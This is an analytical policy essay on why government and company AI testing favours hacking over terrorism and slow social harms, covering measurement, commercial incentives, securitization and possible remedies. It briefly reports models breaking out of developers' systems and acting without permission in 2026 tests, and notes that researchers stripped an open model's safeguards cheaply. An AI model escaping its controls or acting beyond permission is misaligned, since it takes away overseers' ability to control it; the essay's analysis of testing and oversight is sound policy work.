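A hacking test has a clear result because the model either gets into the machine or doesn't. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Officials can use such a trend to decide when to strengthen safeguards without waiting for an attack, but they have no similar measure for loneliness or trust.

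This is a good reason to test hacking before release but a poor reason to leave out terrorism, which researchers can also test. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) describes two academic efforts that preceded Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark. One made 2,250 extremism-related requests across five platforms, and the other used 3,840 prompts. Neither shows whether an attack would succeed, but a hacking score doesn't show how much damage a model would do to a well-defended company either. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring what a person and a model can do together, which would suit bomb-making as well as hacking.

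The two kinds of test measure different things. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, separates what a model can do from what it agrees to do. A model that reasons like a trained chemist will understand explosives, so he thinks testers should concentrate on whether it helps people who want to make them. Developers can improve refusals between releases, so a bad result on a terrorism test may be a reason to fix the model's refusals, while an extreme result on a hacking test may be a reason to withhold the model.

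Measuring a risk also prevents harm only if somebody can act on the results. In July 2026, the British and American testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. On average it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. Moonshot published the model's weights four days later, Hadley reports. Testing only the most capable models can also miss risks from cheaper ones, which are improving too. *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers increasingly worry about these cheaper models.

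Speed is another reason to put hacking first, because one flaw in shared software can expose many organisations at once. Governments usually have longer to react to falling trust or worsening job prospects, although that damage may be harder to reverse.

Predictions of sudden digital catastrophe have a poor record. In RUSI's *AI and Cyber* (2025), Tom Johansmeyer noted that analysts had been forecasting "cyberwar" since 1993, and that Russian hacking had produced disappointing results in the war in Ukraine. He feared that exaggerated warnings about AI would draw effort away from problems such as disinformation and food security. His complaint that the warnings relied on extrapolation is out of date after the tests and attacks of 2026. His doubts about catastrophe have held up better, since the official warnings that autumn described more attacks but no disaster.

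The best reason to give hacking extra weight is that it makes other harms possible. A model that can break out of its developer's systems can act without permission, as happened during tests in summer 2026, and a thief who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Booz Allen, which sells cyber defence, cites one of those incidents in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) when it calls for faster investment in the field.

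Persuasion works this way too, not just hacking. Many break-ins begin when someone tricks an employee, so a persuasive model might get past defences that a technically skilled one could not. A government that people no longer trust will also find it harder to manage an epidemic or a blackout. The argument therefore supports more testing of persuasion.

### Whether other institutions have it covered

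Police, intelligence services and online platforms were dealing with terrorism long before chatbots existed. European Union law gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after the authorities alert them, and Britain also requires removal. Technology companies cooperate through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), whose 2025 working groups had 178 participants from 40 countries (GIFCT, 2025).

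These arrangements are better at finding propaganda than at finding dangerous models. The forum's shared database stores digital fingerprints of known extremist content, so one platform can recognise material that another has removed. Heath points out that AI-made material can evade this system and that the database doesn't cover the ways people misuse models.

The argument that existing institutions already deal with a risk would also count against giving attention to hacking, which has its own agencies and a large security industry. Such institutions are a reason to fund only the work they leave undone, such as testing whether new AI models can help people carry out bombings.

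A different problem with government tests of political content is that a state that could block a model for spreading falsehoods could also punish a developer whose model criticised its leaders. Heath notes that Russia and Sri Lanka have restricted technology platforms over alleged misinformation about terrorist attacks or support for extremism. This is a strong reason to stop officials from deciding which political claims a model may make, but it has little bearing on help with a bombing or on dependence on chatbots. Investigators can also identify a covert foreign campaign by who runs it, without judging whether its opinions are correct.

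Concentrating on hacking does not keep governments out of politics. CAISI, for example, checked DeepSeek's models for Chinese government narratives. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports on the lawsuit over the secret American testing framework and the suspicion that it could hide political manipulation of AI models. Nobody has shown that this is happening, but outsiders cannot rule it out while the framework remains secret.

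### Do people study what is easy to measure?

If convenience determines which risks get attention, the neglected ones should mostly be hard to measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that strong scores on narrow tests can create a false sense of security and distract from wider risks. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested part of the convenience explanation. They examined 186 reports that developers published with new models, along with 248 later sources, and interviewed ten people who worked for developers.

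Reports included little about privacy or the working conditions of content moderators, partly because researchers lack reliable methods for assessing them. But reporting on environmental impact fell sharply even though developers can measure energy use. Its average level of detail, scored from 0 to 3, fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. These averages cover only 4 and 11 models, and the mix of developers changed, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies.

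The difficulty of measuring social harm explains some of its neglect, but not all. Difficulty of measurement also poorly explains the lack of thresholds for help with ordinary bombs, because testers can measure that help fairly easily. The explanation would look even weaker if researchers developed a reliable test for chatbot dependence and companies declined to use it.

### Do companies avoid risks that make them look bad?

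The fall in environmental reporting fits a commercial explanation better. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies had stopped reporting because they didn't want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews cannot show how common this is, but two companies put manipulation back in their documents after a European code required them to cover it, which fits the same pattern.

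Franklin argues that company frameworks cover risks if controlling them lets the companies keep selling, and neglect risks that the companies help cause, such as market concentration and job losses. Franklin's scores only partly support this. Anthropic's policy scored 0.3 out of 3 on economic risks, the same as the average for all 21 instruments. On governance risks, which include the concentration of power in AI companies, it scored 1.3, compared with an average of 0.85. Public bodies seem to neglect economic harm about as badly as Anthropic does, so company interests cannot be the only cause.

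Commercial interest can also increase attention to social harm. Interviewees told Reuel and colleagues that companies test heavily for toxic content because it could embarrass them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published unflattering findings about users' emotional attachment and break-ins by their models. The commercial explanation would be stronger if companies regularly found harm in their products and kept the results private, but outsiders would have trouble discovering that.

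### Do researchers lack the right expertise?

Hadley describes a gulf between AI safety researchers and people who know how terrorists behave. The best numerical evidence is for a related divide, between research on AI safety and research on AI ethics, which covers problems such as bias and accountability. Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two fields.

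The study shows that research on ethics and safety is separate, but researchers were not ignoring present social harms. Its sample contained 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety. The papers on social harms may have had less influence on companies' thresholds and governments' tests. The study also did not compare computer scientists with specialists in terrorism.

Missing expertise is a weak explanation for the omission at the largest companies. Microsoft helped found the counterterrorism forum and has its own procedures for violent extremist content, and Heath says nearly all the AI labs or their parent companies have joined. These companies have access to people who understand extremism, yet the main frameworks do not treat it as a separate risk. Either those specialists have little say in the frameworks, or they agree with the omission. If companies gave them a formal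 role and the frameworks still left extremism out, a lack of expertise could no longer explain the omission.

### Do officials choose risks that fit their agencies?

Some evidence shows that agencies describe AI in terms that suit their own work. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded the themes in 25 American texts. In a 2019 report by a national security commission, 10.67% of the coded passages concerned militarization and 3.34% concerned regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. Comparing two documents written four years apart cannot isolate the effect of an agency's mission, but the difference is in the expected direction.

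Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) finds that the United States, the European Union and China all describe AI as a security matter but regulate it differently. China's government tends to treat AI threats as threats to social stability and national development. In Britain, AI and cybersecurity used to be separate subjects but have increasingly merged in policy debate, according to Muller's *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus* (2025).

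Terrorism fits this explanation poorly, because some of the world's best-funded agencies already work on it. The explanation fits better if it is limited to agencies with staff who can examine software. The NSA and CISA have such staff, while counterterrorism agencies mostly investigate people. The White House order involves the Department of Homeland Security in testing only through CISA, although the department also works on terrorism. Slow social harm fits the explanation best, because labour, education and health departments are each responsible for only part of it. The explanation would be wrong if these bodies gained testing teams and still showed no interest.

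### What a security framing costs

The word "security" affects which harms seem relevant. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that safety means preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an attacker. A security programme therefore suits harms from hackers and terrorists, but not harms such as a chatbot gradually weakening its users' friendships.

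Political scientists use the term securitization for the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a security matter. Someone with authority presents the issue as a threat to survival, and if the audience agrees, leaders can take measures that normal politics would not allow. The theory is about whether people accept the claim, not whether it is true.

Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009) applied this theory to hacking. They found that warnings typically described a rapid chain of disasters, with failed networks bringing down banks, power and transport. Nothing on that scale had happened, but nobody could prove it never would. They also described "technification", in which leaders treat a political question as a technical one for experts to settle. The June 2026 order is arguably an example, because making hacking the only ability that triggers review was a political decision, but the NSA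 director's judgment about whether a model passes the threshold looks purely technical.

Their main case was Estonia in 2007, when attackers overwhelmed the websites of the government, banks and news media during a dispute over a Soviet war memorial. The *New York Times* called it "the first real war in cyberspace", but nobody died and the attackers did not break into the systems that run power or transport. NATO did not treat it as a military attack, though it adopted a cyber defence policy and backed a new research centre in Tallinn. The talk of war was excessive, but some of the precautions look sensible given later attacks.

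The clearest problem with the American testing programme is its secrecy, as the White House has not made the framework public. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, since developers could train models to pass them and attackers might learn from them. They have less reason to hide which risks they test for or how many models fail. Britain's institute publishes success rates and describes its simulated networks without giving readers instructions for hacking.

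Outsiders also need a way to check whether officials are too lenient. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, Khlaaf (2025) warned in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that superficial security checks could lead to models being approved for military use before they were ready. A government that wants to use a model has a reason to pass it, and a weak standard is harder to notice when the test is classified.

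Security concerns can also widen state power quickly. In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel notes that the June export controls on Anthropic's models formally applied only to foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, but led Anthropic to suspend access for everyone. The controls came ten days after Trump's order disclaimed compulsory licensing. Hurel accepts that governments may need early access to models, but wants published rules on what triggers a review and how long access lasts. In Europe, a published law already gives regulators the power to evaluate models.

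None of this shows that officials have exaggerated the danger, because securitization theory explains how a warning gains political force, not how likely an attack is. Security measures can also help people outside the country that adopts them. For example, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that if the United States made companies protect their models from Chinese theft, this would also keep the models from criminals and terrorists. They prefer to handle most AI risks through ordinary regulation, such as the reporting rules that already apply to medicines and aircraft. Governments could test models' hacking abilities thoroughly under such rules without emergency powers.

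### Counterterrorism has similar costs

Moving attention from hacking to terrorism would not remove these problems. After the September 2001 attacks, the American government used the fight against terrorism to justify digital surveillance and large-scale searches of personal data. A New York police unit also mapped Muslim neighbourhoods and listened to conversations in cafés and shops. A senior officer testified in 2012 that the unit's reports had not produced a single lead in his six years in charge.

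Chatbots could greatly broaden such surveillance, because people tell them private things. The shooting at Tumbler Ridge has increased pressure on AI companies to report dangerous users to the police. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A monitoring system that catches 99 of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users would produce about 100,000 false reports, or roughly a thousand for each plotter. If the system treats Arabic or religious language as suspicious, most of those reports could be about innocent Muslims.

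Better tests could reduce this danger. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) argue in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* that jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and people drawn to violence for its own sake use AI in different ways. Testing for each pattern should catch more dangerous requests than a general filter for extremist words, and would make it harder to treat one community as the whole problem. Governments can run these tests without monitoring users, because the tests grade only a model's answers.

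### What the remedies would cost

Critics have proposed several remedies, which differ mainly in who would have to act.

| Remedy | Who would do it | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate terrorism tests | Developers, government institutes and specialists | Expert time, and refusals of some legitimate questions | Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards |
| Social-harm thresholds | Developers, probably under a legal duty | Long trials and delayed products | Somebody must decide how much harm is too much |
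| Independent monitoring of society | Statistics agencies and universities | Large surveys, years of work and risks to privacy | It detects harm only after it has begun |
| Networks of testers and specialists | Existing industry and counterterrorism bodies | Staff, vetting and legal work | Members may ignore what they learn |

Terrorism tests would be the quickest to introduce, because a non-profit has already built one. Hadley wants separate scores for how often a model helps and how useful its help is. He also wants developers to try removing their own safeguards before they publish a model's weights. A basic version of this check would be cheap, since researchers in one experiment cut the refusal rate of a fairly large open model to about 1% for less than $200. Acting on the result would cost more, because a developer might have to delay or cancel a release. Stricter refusals would also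 obstruct some historians, journalists and researchers who study extremism.

A bill in the US Congress would require intelligence officials to assess terrorists' use of AI every year for six years. Heath notes that the bill would not require any developer to test or change a model. The assessments would provide useful evidence for setting priorities, but they are a poor substitute for testing.

Social-harm thresholds would have to apply during a staged release. For example, a developer would expand access to a new feature only if loneliness among its first users stayed below a set level. Companies would have an incentive to choose a lenient level or a questionnaire that reveals little. Reuel and colleagues suggest common reporting templates and legal protection for companies that publish unfavourable results in good faith. Somebody outside the company would still have to set the level, which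 requires a judgment about values as well as evidence.

Independent monitoring could show whether harm is spreading across society, including among people who don't use AI. It would be expensive for AI research but not for AI philanthropy. At an invented price of $20 per response, surveying 314,000 people every three months for three years would cost about $75 million, or 4% of what Manifund's listed funders expected to give in 2026. The surveys alone could not prove that AI caused a change. Companies would also need to share usage data without exposing individual users.

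Companies' reports on misuse are another form of monitoring. NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) praises Anthropic for documenting real attempts at misuse, including biological research that could have harmful uses. These reports are better evidence than hypothetical scenarios, but they cover only what a company detected and chose to publish.

Sharing reports of misuse would make the other remedies work better. Heath proposes that AI companies, platforms and governments send reports of terrorist misuse to a central body, which would check them and distribute the findings. The counterterrorism forum, which in early 2026 started a group for sharing warning signs, could run this system. Czerwinsky and Macdonald want outside researchers to contribute as well, and suggest the Alan Turing Institute's collection of AI disinformation incidents as a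 model. The system would cost little compared with a large trial, though companies would need legal rules for sharing information about their users. Heath also wants the government testing institutes to have permanent staff working on extremism, with funding that does not depend on temporary provisions in other laws.
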